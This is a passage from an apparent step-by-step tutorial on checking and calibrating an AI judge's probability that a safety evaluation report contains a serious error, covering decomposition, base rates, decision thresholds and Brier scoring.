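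3. **Ask about the parts in separate chats.** The branches must not overlap, so each question asks about the first serious error in a fixed order. The model gives 0.12 to an incomplete list of routes to harm, 0.20 to faulty tests, 0.10 to different conditions in use, 0.08 to any other serious error and 0.75 to no serious error. The total is 1.25. The four kinds of error add up to 0.50, so after division the probability of an error is 0.50/1.25, or 0.40.

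4. **Split the question differently.** The reviewer now asks which section contains the first serious error. The model gives 0.20 to the methods, 0.10 to the results, 0.08 to the conclusions, 0.04 to anywhere else and 0.78 to no serious error. The total is 1.20, and the probability of an error is 0.42/1.20, or 0.35. The two splits average 0.375.

5. **Compare the gap with ordinary variation.** The rebuilt judgment is 0.075 higher than the direct one, while repeated direct answers stayed within 0.02 of their average. The reviewer treats the gap as a reason to investigate and doesn't yet change any number.

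6. **Examine the evidence behind the answers.** The testers had not given the model a tool that it will have in use. The assistant counted this fact twice, under faulty tests and under different conditions. The reviewer assigns it to the tests and repeats the question about conditions, whose probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The first split now gives 0.45/1.20, or 0.375, and the average of the two splits is about 0.36. The direct answers had ignored a missing route to harm. When the reviewer points it out and asks again, the direct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.34.

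7. **Check the result against past cases.** Among the 50 earlier reports, 18 had a similar difference in tools, and 6 of those had a serious error. That gives 6/18, or 0.33, although with only 18 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.56. The reviewer settles on 0.35. The agreement between 0.36, 0.34 and 0.33 is less impressive than it looks, because all three figures depend partly on the same missing tool.

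8. **Decide what to do.** If missing a serious error would cost ten times as much as a second full review, and that review would find the error, the review is worthwhile at any probability above 0.10. Every figure since step 1 leads to the same decision. If a missed error would cost only two and a half times as much, the cutoff is 0.40. The undivided total of 0.50 from step 3 would then have led to a second review, while the final 0.35 does not.

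9. **Record the outcome.** When someone later establishes whether the report was sound, the reviewer scores the direct, rebuilt and final probabilities separately. After a few dozen reports, the Brier scores will begin to show which of them deserves the most trust for this judge and this kind of report. To keep those scores from depending only on reports that looked suspicious, the reviewer also sends a random sample of the approved ones for a full second review.
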